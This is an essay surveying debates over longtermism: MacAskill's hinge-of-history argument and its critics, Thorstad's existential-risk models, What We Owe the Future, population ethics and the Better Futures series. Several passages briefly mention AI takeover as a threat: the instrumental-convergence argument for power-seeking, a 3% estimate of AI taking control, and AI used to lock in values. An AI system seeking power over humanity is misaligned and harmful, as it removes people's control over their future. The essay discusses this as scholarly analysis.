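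Strong enough evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Getting from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. In 2020 MacAskill thought the case for a decisive century consisted of informal arguments supported by no data and few trends, so he couldn't see how it could be strong enough.

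He also finds the claim fishy. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet you believe what you see when someone deals it. If the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if you conclude that you are among the most influential people ever, you should suspect your reasoning. People notice their own era more than others. More than 2,000 years ago Li Si, urging the ruler of Qin to conquer China, called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Longtermists also have a motive to exaggerate, since they want the world to take extinction more seriously.

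### Why later people may do better

The second argument is that influence has been growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. We would rather he had left his money to us than spent it on what he thought was good. Since 1970, scientists have discovered the danger of a nuclear winter, and philosophers have begun to study population ethics seriously. If knowledge keeps growing, our successors will probably choose better than we do. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of picking the right project should leave her money to a successor with an 80 per cent chance, even if the money earns no interest.

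MacAskill doesn't recommend saving for ever, because learning will slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to influence. He also concedes that our time is unusual because we all live on one planet, where a small group can still affect everyone, and because the economy is growing extraordinarily fast. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so such growth can't last. Fast growth also makes it more likely that people will soon invent whatever technology settles the future. He calls this the best argument against his view, but says it applies to the next few thousand years, not to our century in particular.

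### Ord and Mogensen reply

Toby Ord proposed a starting probability that favours early times, based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for estimating an unknown rate. Suppose the most influential century is the one in which a single event settles the future. If *n* centuries have passed without that event, the prior gives the next century a chance of 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2). After 3,000 centuries, about as long as our species has existed, the chance is roughly one in 6,000, however many people are still to come.

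In a footnote, MacAskill objects that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. In the example, it gives about a 99 per cent chance that the event has already happened, but we can see that nobody has yet ended humanity or locked in its values. MacAskill also objects that Ord treats "most influential" differently from "funniest". There is a good reason to do so, because people can affect those who come after them but not those who came before. MacAskill thinks this matters little, because the first person ever born has only about twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person. He is right if influence fades smoothly, but if one event settles everything, people born after it have hardly any influence. He would count that possibility as a reason to discount the future rather than a reason to call our time influential, but either way it weighs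 against saving.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, thinks MacAskill has replaced Parfit's claim with one that is nearly its opposite. MacAskill's version says we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who *will* live. If we knew that, we would know that humanity survives, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

Mogensen suggests saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. The starting probability then rises enormously, because we have to calculate it for each possible future and average the results. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. The chance that you are among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 1 million ÷ 7.7 billion, or one in 77,000. That is still small, but it is 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million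 trillion. The change is even greater for centuries. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it is the most influential one left. It might be the most influential only because no others follow it, but that possibility still matters to a donor, because money saved for successors who never exist achieves nothing.

Mogensen also doubts the second argument, because he finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investing, but seems to count spreading good values as spending. The donor also needs to know whether spending does more good than investing today. The European of 1600 could do little good by spending, but perhaps he could do just as little by investing. If opportunities for both have improved at the same rate, the trend gives today's donor no reason to save.

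### What one more century is worth

If our century is no more dangerous than later ones, preventing extinction now is worth much less than longtermists usually suppose. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this with a model he extended from work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Getting through this century brings *v* plus a chance of further centuries, which comes to *v* ÷ *r* in all. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through it by *f* × *r*. The gain is therefore:

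*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The risk cancels out. Suppose *f* is 10 per cent:

- If *r* is 20 per cent, the action cuts it to 18 per cent. Survival is worth 5*v*, and 2 per cent of that is 0.1*v*.
- If *r* is 2 per cent, the action cuts it to 1.8 per cent. Survival is worth 50*v*, and 0.2 per cent of that is also 0.1*v*.

A higher risk gives the action more to prevent, but it leaves less of a future to save.

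This removes most of the advantage that Greaves and MacAskill claim for AI safety. On their figures, spending $1 billion on it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If *r* is 20 per cent and ten billion people live in each century, preventing a catastrophe saves 50 billion lives on average, so the $1 billion saves 500,000. Spent on bed nets, it would save 250,000. AI safety still saves twice as many lives, compared with 4,000 times as many on their restricted estimate.

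In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tests assumptions that might restore the higher values. With *r* at 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in the risk of every future century is worth only about 0.56*v*. If the value of a century grows in proportion to how far off it is, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v*. Assuming a time of perils, with high risk now and low risk for ever after, raises the value most. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent when the risk starts at 20 per cent.

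| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. If you had a 20 per cent chance of dying each day for a weekend, you should do a lot to protect yourself. If the danger lasted a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so you might as well enjoy the time you had.

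Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the danger to pass:

- *Wisdom.* Humanity might learn to cooperate. But some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so acting as one would make safety at most 20 times as important to them as it is now.
- *Wealth.* Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists fear new technology, and he assumes that societies spend their money optimally.
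- *Space.* Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids. But Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000 and total existential risk at one in six.

These criticisms are fair, but in a footnote Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by putting one authority in charge of every risk. This omission is serious because many of the people he is answering think AI will settle the future one way or the other.

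### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accuses longtermists of three further errors.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over all of them. Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. That holds only if the cut applies to the total risk over the next billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, and we can't do much now about the risks people will face a million years from now.

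The second is to forget about other dangers. On one of their models, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cost $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the total risk is 20 per cent a century, and the money reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

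The third is to count how many people a planet could support instead of how many will be born. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, funding AI safety does as much good as funding bed nets if 25 billion more people will live, so this projection would leave the two about equal.

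"Mistakes" is too strong a word for some of this, because Thorstad accepts the moral arithmetic and disputes what goes into it, and nobody can be confident about inputs such as birth rates in the year 2500. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that the expected value stays enormous if there is even a modest chance that risk will one day fall almost to zero. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that two perilous centuries will give way to a risk of one in a million per century. In that future, the 10 per cent cut is worth about 16,000*v*, so the 1 per cent chance of it adds about 160*v* to the expected value. Acting on a 1 per cent chance is hardly fanatical. To defeat this reply, Thorstad would have to show that a lasting fall in risk is very unlikely, not just that the arguments for it are weak.

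### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill has since supplied some of the evidence he once found missing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Each year running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper, and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold.
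3. Once AI does as much research as people do, which they think likely within two decades, total effort will grow at something like AI's pace.
4. Discoveries get harder to make, and researchers get in each other's way. Allowing for both, a century of progress in a decade needs about 600 times as much research effort by the end of it. Their conservative scenario gives 10 million times.

Laboratory work could slow this down, since thinking faster doesn't speed up a drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that even if this raises the requirement to 10,000 times, the conservative scenario easily meets it. They add that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. This reply is weaker, because a century of progress in mathematics might disrupt the world much less than a century of progress in every field.

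If they are right, governments will have to make irreversible decisions very quickly, about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and who controls the AI. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They think that aligned AI could handle some of these problems later, but that rivals need to work on agreements to share power before the intelligence explosion starts.

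This evidence mostly outweighs the hinge argument rather than refuting it. It also doesn't need to be as strong as MacAskill's factor of 10 million suggests. In the hinge paper, he allowed that if there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within our own 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, 10 per cent gives our century a 0.1 per cent chance. Raising that to 10 per cent takes a Bayes factor of only about 110, which the trends in AI could plausibly provide. They don't remove his worry about bias, because Li Si was also sure that his own time was decisive.

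Some of the evidence is also in dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes a leading argument for expecting an AI takeover, that power helps with almost any goal. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. If he is right, AI takeover is less likely than many people fear. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about people using AI to seize power, which his objection doesn't address.

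Their forecast would also make the time of perils short. If it lasts one century and the risk then falls to one in 10,000 per century, Thorstad's 10 per cent cut in risk is worth 200*v*. But fast progress doesn't explain why the risk would stay low. A regime powerful enough to suppress every danger might keep it low, but MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent that concentration of power.

### Saving for years instead of centuries

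In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note for Forethought, MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare futures in which AI does all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask where a given effort would do the most good. People often favour preparing for the earliest date, because an AI takeover is more likely then and fewer people are working on that case. MacAskill and Taylor reply that a later date gives altruists time to learn more and gather resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and at that rate eight extra years would multiply its resources by two to six.

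MacAskill and Taylor also ask how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. MacAskill estimates that it would be 54 per cent better with the 2035 date than with 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely and gives good values a better chance. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk at least 1.54 times as much with that date as with 2035. MacAskill and Taylor think experts who can start work immediately may well manage this, but that donors should plan for a date closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future beyond survival, they tentatively favour dates more than ten years away. They admit that the earliest date might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day.

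So MacAskill still sees a case for saving, but over a much shorter period. At 5 per cent a year, money invested now would grow about two and a half times by the end of 2045, compared with 17,000 times over two centuries.

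## What We Owe the Future: lasting change and the value of future lives

In the hinge paper, MacAskill denies only that we live at the most influential time ever. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, he says there is a very strong case that our time is "enormously influential". The book, published in August 2022, is about what we should do with that influence. Its case for longtermism has three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better.

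MacAskill supports the first premise with the example of a broken bottle. If he leaves the glass on a hiking trail and a child cuts herself on it, the harm matters just as much whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. For the second, he returns to the million-year lifespan of a typical mammal species. If humanity lasts that long at today's population, 80 trillion people are still to come, ten thousand for each person alive today. He spends much of the book defending the third.

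The book's conclusion is weaker than strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions, while the book calls these effects only one key priority. It also accepts that we may care more about our families, our fellow citizens and people who have benefited us.

In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for *Utilitas*, Plant (2023) objects that even this conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers also matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. MacAskill could reply that future people, unlike philosophers, can't vote and may outnumber everyone else ten thousand to one. But that reply depends on comparing groups by size and neglect, and Plant is right that the book never compares longtermism with a rival cause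 such as global poverty.

Plant also doubts the first premise. The bottle story assumes that the child will exist, whereas most people of the far future may never exist, depending on what we do. He also raises the non-identity problem, which means we can't make the far future better for anyone in particular. MacAskill can restate the third premise to say that whoever lives then could have better lives, which covers changes to values and institutions. But to count the trillions of good lives that extinction would prevent as a loss, he needs the claim that it is good for happy people to exist, which he doesn't defend until chapter 8.

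### A test for lasting change

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, divide the long-run value of a change into three factors, which they multiply together:

- *Significance* is the average value the change adds per year while it lasts.
- *Persistence* is how long it lasts.
- *Contingency* is how far it depends on a particular action. It is low if the same thing would soon have happened anyway.

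The book's first example is the glyptodont, a giant relative of the armadillo. Human hunters probably killed the last of them about 12,000 years ago. Their extinction is extremely persistent, since it may last until the end of the universe. But it wasn't very contingent, because other hunters would probably have killed them if those hunters hadn't. *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, since nobody but Charlotte Brontë would have written it.

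Suppose a campaign wins a ban that does 1 unit of good a year and lasts 10,000 years. Without the campaign, the ban would have come 50 years later. The ban's contingency is then 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.005, and the campaign is worth 1 × 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 units. The campaign would be worth the same if the ban lasted longer, because it only brought the ban forward by 50 years.

When the factors are uncertain, multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a reform is equally likely to be inevitable and last 10,000 years, or to depend entirely on you and last 100 years. Average persistence is 5,050 years and average contingency is a half, which suggests a gain of 2,525 years. The true expected gain is 50 years. MacAskill mentions this problem in a note but thinks it matters little for his purposes. It may matter more than he thinks, because whatever makes a change last often makes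 it likely to happen anyway.

### Was abolition inevitable?

MacAskill's main example of a lasting moral change is the abolition of slavery. *What We Owe the Future* gives evidence against the common assumption, associated with the historian Eric Williams, that slavery ended because it had become unprofitable. In 1805–06, just before Britain banned the slave trade, its colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the planters £20 million, and British shoppers paid 48 per cent more for sugar over the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery.

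David Brion Davis, a leading historian of slavery, said that a "vast mountain of empirical evidence" had undermined Williams's explanation. Adam Hochschild, another historian, wanted MacAskill to stress that Williams still deserves credit for showing how slave profits helped pay for the start of the Industrial Revolution.

MacAskill gives more of the credit to campaigners, beginning with a few Quakers. Benjamin Lay kept a shop in Barbados, where starving slaves stole food from him. He whipped some of them, regretted it, and later spent years denouncing slave owners in Pennsylvania. Other Quakers took up the cause, and by 1814 about one British adult in eight had signed a petition against the slave trade. Slave revolts in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica also turned opinion against slavery.

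The argument that abolition might not have happened draws heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. *What We Owe the Future* quotes his view that organised opposition to slavery was "odd rather than inevitable". Brown thinks that if the American colonies had stayed in the empire, planters there and in the Caribbean might have formed a lobby strong enough to defeat abolition. Slavery has also returned after declining. It had almost disappeared from England and France by the end of the twelfth century, but both countries later became major slave traders. Several Chinese dynasties tried to restrict or abolish it, without lasting success. Even after abolition, the Nazis used about 11 million forced labourers.

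Historians disagree about how strongly abolition supports this argument. David Eltis argues that liberal ideas made abolition very likely, because people who believed in equal rights could not consistently defend slavery. MacAskill answers that societies tolerate inconsistency for a long time, for example by punishing cruelty to dogs while running factory farms. But Brown, who had called the British movement "a historical accident", took back the word "accident" in conversation with MacAskill because abolition had many causes. Michael Taylor, who has written about the fight over the 1833 act, thinks slavery could have lasted longer in the British Empire, but only by decades.

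MacAskill states his own view precisely only in the notes. He thinks it more likely than not that, if we reran history a hundred times, between ten and ninety of the runs would reach today's technology with at least 1 per cent of people in slavery. Elsewhere he cites a figure of about 0.5 per cent for people now living in forced labour or forced marriage. The definitions differ, but his claim could be true even if slavery in those runs were only about twice as common as it is today.

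Plant doubts that abolition was contingent for long, because several people tend to have the same moral idea at around the same time. If Peter Singer hadn't written *Animal Liberation*, Plant argues, somebody else would have thought of animal rights. In Plant's view, ending slavery 300 years early would be a magnificent achievement but a poor example for a book whose British subtitle is "A Million-Year View".

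### Value lock-in

MacAskill can reply that 300 years might be long enough for the delay to become permanent. He compares civilisation to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. If powerful AI had arrived while most countries still practised slavery, their rulers might have used it to preserve slavery indefinitely.

MacAskill uses ancient China as his historical model for value lock-in. Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and Daoists competed for influence until the Qin dynasty, which favoured Legalism, conquered its rivals, burned books and executed scholars. The Qin soon fell, and under the Han dynasty Confucianism became the philosophy of government. It kept that position, with interruptions, for most of the next two thousand years.

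Even so, Confucian rule ended. Rulers die, their successors change their minds, and foreign powers invade. An AI regime could escape these limits, since software can outlast any ruler. People still run Atari's 1977 version of *Pong*, for example. MacAskill therefore puts the chance of lock-in at more than 80 per cent at some point if civilisation survives, and more than 10 per cent this century. He doesn't assume that a single set of values would win.

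Plant says the appeal to AI sounds "worryingly like special pleading", since people always think their own time is special. Writing in 2023, he also admitted that GPT-4 had made AGI a very present concern, and progress since then has strengthened MacAskill's reply. But that progress isn't evidence that anyone in the past has deliberately shaped the far future.

*The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (Prospect, 2022) asks what happens if the values we fight to preserve are wrong. MacAskill would delay lock-in and build a society that keeps exploring, with free debate and a variety of political experiments, so that better views can win over time. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, objects that longtermists want to lock in good values when they should avoid lock-in altogether. This objection mostly misses MacAskill's view, but he does concede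 that protecting free debate permanently might require locking in some rules, and a government that rejects free debate will see those rules as one more ideology.

### The book's estimates

MacAskill put most of his probabilities in a single endnote and warned that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out. The first four rows of the table cover every way the century could go, so their probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

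| Outcome by 2100 | Estimate in 2022 | Has AI progress overtaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slows towards stagnation | 35% | Yes, too high |
| Growth speeds up, perhaps because of AI | 30% | Yes, too low |
| Growth continues at 2–4% a year | 25% | Yes, probably too high |
| A catastrophe kills billions | 10% | Partly |
| Civilisation ends, leaving aside AI takeover | 0.1–1% | Not clearly |
| AI takes control from humanity | about 3% | Its timing, at least |
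| Values become locked in | over 10% | Yes, probably too low |
| Technology falls back to pre-industrial levels | about 1% | Not clearly |

The AI forecasts are the most dated part of *What We Owe the Future*. Drawing on surveys of researchers and comparisons between computers and brains, the book suggests perhaps a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and 50 per cent by 2050. It also cites a forecast based on how long other ambitious technologies took, which had a central estimate of only 20 per cent by 2100. The leading language models at the time included GPT-3. In their 2026 note, MacAskill and Mia Taylor take seriously the possibility that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027.

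MacAskill's estimate for stagnation depended on an expected shortage of researchers. Ideas get harder to find, and American research has become about 41 times less productive since the 1930s. He cautiously estimated that each doubling of the level of technology takes four times as much research effort as the last. Countries have kept up by training more scientists, but he expected the world's population to start falling soon after 2050. If 3 per cent of a fixed population's work goes into research, two more doublings would require 48 per cent, and a third would be impossible.

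AI undermines this argument because people can create more AI systems that do research without waiting for anyone to be born. By 2025 MacAskill was also forecasting much faster progress. A long stagnation is now plausible mainly if government action or a catastrophe halts AI development.

**War.** MacAskill thinks most of the risk this century comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers, but he gives no separate probability for such a war in the note. He doesn't find the peace since 1945 very reassuring. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that even with a 2 per cent chance of a major war each year, 70 years of peace would happen about a quarter of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war between 2022 and 2100 would be almost 80 per cent. War may also be more likely when one power overtakes another, as China may overtake America, though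 researchers disagree about why. Most such wars presumably wouldn't kill billions, since otherwise his 10 per cent estimate for catastrophe would be far too low.

Apart from AI, the extinction risk that most worried MacAskill was engineered diseases. Pathogens escape even from careful laboratories. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British site that made vaccines against it. MacAskill estimates one accidental infection for every 250 full-time staff in the laboratories he considered. In November 2021, forecasts on the website Metaculus implied a 0.6 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 95 per cent of people by 2100. Toby Ord is more worried, and puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty.

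MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would recover from a collapse to pre-industrial technology at 95 per cent or more. Some countries could probably feed themselves after a nuclear war. Australia, for example, produces six times as many calories as its people eat. Survivors would also have libraries, scrap metal and crops that farmers have bred for thousands of years. But they would need an energy source to industrialise again. The remaining surface coal holds about as much energy as people got from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. If we burn the coal that is easy to reach, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery below 90 per cent.

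A recovered civilisation might collapse again, and the first collapse would be evidence that civilisations are fragile. In MacAskill's illustration, you are 90 per cent confident in a model that gives a 1 per cent chance of collapse per century, and 10 per cent confident in one that gives 40 per cent. Your overall estimate is 4.9 per cent. After one collapse, you should be about 82 per cent confident in the more pessimistic model, which raises the chance of a second collapse to about 33 per cent.

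**Climate change.** By MacAskill's figures, burning all recoverable fossil fuels would most likely warm the world by about seven degrees. He doubts that this would end civilisation. Even with fifteen degrees of warming, he says, North America, Europe and China would stay below the temperatures that kill the main food crops. Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now one of the movement's fiercest critics, put this claim to scientists, and several rejected it. The claim is certainly a poor guide to whether people could eat, because drought could ruin a harvest, or heat could make farm work impossible, well before the plants reached their lethal limit. MacAskill told Publishers Weekly that seven degrees would be "utterly catastrophic", so the dispute is about whether civilisation could survive it.

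### Is it good to make happy people?

How bad extinction would be depends partly on whether the intuition of neutrality is correct. This is the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. If it is correct, a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would be terrible only for the people it killed.

MacAskill's main argument against the intuition of neutrality comes from the philosopher John Broome, one of his doctoral supervisors, who was drawn to the intuition but gave it up. A couple can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or wait and have a different child who won't. Both children would be happy overall. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one must be as good as having the other. But having the child without migraines is plainly better, so neutrality is false.

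The philosopher Kieran Setiya, reviewing the book for the Boston Review, defended neutrality and warned that "a moral arithmetic is only as good as its axioms". Broome's argument relies on an axiom its opponents can reject, that if one option is neither better nor worse than another, the two are equally good. Some things may be too different to rank. You might think a career in music is neither better nor worse than one in law, and still think so when the law firm offers another £100 a year. The couple could regard having a child in the same way. MacAskill admits in a note that he set this possibility aside to keep the chapter manageable.

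Broome replied with an example in which a policy gives everyone alive a mild headache for life and also leads to a billion extra happy people. The headaches alone make the world worse. But if a world with the extra people can't be ranked against one without them, the policy as a whole may also make the world neither better nor worse. Adding people, which is supposedly neutral, would then have cancelled out something bad. A defender of neutrality may still find this awkward result easier to accept than a duty to fill the galaxy with people.

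### The repugnant conclusion

If adding happy people does make the world better, the simplest theory is the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being. It leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all extremely happy. An argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer shows that other theories also struggle to avoid this conclusion.

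1. World A has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 100.
2. World B has the same people, each at 101, plus a trillion others at 1. Everyone in A is better off, and the extra people have lives worth living, so B seems better than A.
3. World C has the same number of people as B, all at 2. The total is higher, the average is higher and nobody is worse off than anyone else, so C seems better than B.
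4. So C is better than A, although every life in it is barely worth living.

The blogger Scott Alexander rejected this argument in his review of the book. He says that if a philosopher shows him a chain of apparent improvements that ends with seagulls pecking out his eyes, he will decline the first one and stay in World A. That is reasonable if someone is going to lead him down the whole chain. But if the only choice is between A and B, he has to explain why he would turn down B, where everyone from A is happier. He can answer that he is surer the conclusion is wrong than that the principles behind it are right, which is how most people treat paradoxes.

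MacAskill somewhat reluctantly accepts the conclusion. He joined 28 other philosophers in stating that the conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory that leads to it. Plant worries that readers will take this as a sign that philosophers have grudgingly agreed on the total view, when many still consider it a non-starter.

The rival theories also have ugly consequences. On the *average view*, a population is better if its average well-being is higher. If ten million people are in agony at −100, adding ten billion more at −99.9 improves the world because it raises the average. On a *critical level view*, adding a person is good only if her well-being is above some positive level. If that level is 10, it is better to add ten people in agony at −100 than a thousand people at 5, whose lives are worth living, because the first counts as 10 × (−100 − 10) = −1,100 and the second as 1,000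 × (5 − 10) = −5,000.

Since no theory is comfortable, MacAskill gives each some credence and maximises expected choiceworthiness. Suppose you are evenly split between the total view and a critical level of 20. The value of adding a person with well-being *w* is then:

0.5 × *w* + 0.5 × (*w* − 20) = *w* − 10

That is the same as a critical level of 10. If you divide your credence equally among those two views and neutrality, which contributes 0, the result is (2*w* − 20) ÷ 3. Adding the person is still good whenever *w* is above 10, but worth only two-thirds as much. This is how MacAskill arrives at a low but positive critical level, which Plant notes hardly differs from the total view in practice.

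The calculation is unfair to neutrality because it treats "neither better nor worse" as zero, which defenders like the couple above deny. It also assumes that the theories measure value on a common scale. Without one, MacAskill would have to use the voting methods in *Moral Uncertainty* instead.

### Will the future be worth having?

Even on the total view, survival is good only if future lives contain more good than bad. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that how much weight to put on preventing extinction may depend on exactly how good survival would be.

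MacAskill starts with people alive today. In one survey, about 10 per cent of the world's people rated their lives 2 or lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and a British study suggests that life stops being worth living at roughly that level. The study had only 70 participants, some of whom misunderstood the question, and he warns against relying on it. He also thinks that most farmed chickens have bad lives and that, given his critical level, the existence of most wild animals is probably bad.

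MacAskill's optimism about the future depends on an argument about motives. He thinks people often do things because they are good, but rarely because they are bad. As technology gives people more control over the world, he expects them to use it to get more of what they want, and few of them want misery for its own sake. He accepts that the worst possible future would be worse than the best would be good, but thinks the best is much more likely. If the worst were ten times as bad as the best is good, the best would have to be more than ten times as likely for the expected value to be positive.

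Factory farming is the obvious counterexample. Few people want hens to suffer, but billions of hens suffer because it makes eggs cheaper. Technology might eventually produce eggs without hens, but it might also produce digital minds that are useful and miserable. Their owners' indifference would be enough to let this happen, even without cruelty.

MacAskill's optimism is limited. He thinks the expected value of civilisation's survival is positive but less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve. If survival is worth 1 on average, that best future is worth more than 100. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 0.01, while raising the chance of the best future by the same amount gains about 1. On these numbers, trajectory changes could do a hundred times more good than preventing extinction, though he admits it is often less clear how to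 bring them about. Ord is much more hopeful and thinks if we avoid disaster for the next few centuries, we have about an even chance of getting close to the best possible future.

### Does the advice need longtermism?

The book's practical advice is mild. MacAskill compares us to explorers setting out into unknown country, and advises us to do things that are useful in almost any situation, keep our options open and learn more. He recommends clean energy, preparation for pandemics, research on AI safety, donations, and above all a well-chosen career.

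Oliver Burkeman, in the Guardian, called What We Owe the Future "the most inspiring book on 'ethical living' I've ever read". Barton Swaim, in the Wall Street Journal, found "highfalutin truisms, cockamamie analogies and complex discussions leading nowhere". "Future people count" is a truism if it means that we shouldn't poison children who are going to be born anyway, but the claim that we should want trillions more people to exist is not, and Plant and Setiya both think it needs a much better defence.

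Plant makes a related but more careful objection: pandemics, wars and dangerous AI are already good reasons for concern, so he can't see what the promised "moral revolution" would change. Gorichanaz similarly says that anyone could reach the book's advice on vegetarianism, careers and activism without longtermism. This isn't quite fair to MacAskill, who thinks donating does much more good than changing what you eat.

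MacAskill treats the overlap as an advantage. He told Publishers Weekly that longtermism doesn't mean sacrificing the present, because many of the best things we can do for future generations also help people now. Cleaner air alone would justify the cost of clean energy. But if present benefits were enough to justify all the advice, Plant would be right, and there would be little point in persuading anyone to care about the next million years.

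Some priorities depend on longtermism. Campaigners commonly treat a tonne of methane as thirty times as important as a tonne of carbon dioxide, but its effect on temperature in a hundred years is only 7.5 times as large. Methane leaves the air in about twelve years, while carbon dioxide can stay for hundreds of thousands, so a longtermist would worry more about carbon dioxide. She would also be especially careful to leave surface coal in the ground, in case survivors of a collapse need it. She might pay for bunkers that could shelter only a few thousand people, which would be a poor way to save lives today but might prevent extinction.

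The *Prospect* reviewer wishes MacAskill had spent longer on another objection, that later generations will be cleverer than we are and can solve these problems with fewer resources. The reviewer answers that we can't be sure they will, given how badly people have predicted technology. A simpler answer for the worst cases is that nobody can reverse an extinction.

In 2022, MacAskill leaned towards waiting in one respect. Because so much was still unknown, he felt more positive about building a movement that could act decades later than about AI policy that would matter only if AGI came soon. Three years later, he and Fin Moorhouse were urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

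## Better Futures: is survival enough?

MacAskill suggested in *What We Owe the Future* that improving the world humanity ends up with might do far more good than keeping humanity alive. His essay series *Better Futures*, published in August 2025, defends that idea in full. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays, and Philip Trammell co-wrote a technical supplement.

### Surviving and flourishing

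In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors. Surviving (*S*) is the chance that we avoid an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing (*F*) is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid one, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach.

He illustrates this with *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent, figures he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

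- Making survival certain raises this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
- Making the future as good as possible if we survive raises it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

On these numbers, raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent does as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe. Other estimates give very different ratios:

| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
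|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill has become more hopeful about *F*, which weakens his case. In 2022 he put it below 1 per cent. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent and then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. With *S* at 80 per cent, an extra percentage point of *F* was worth more than 80 times as much as an extra point of *S* on his 2022 estimate, but only 8 to 16 times as much on the later one.

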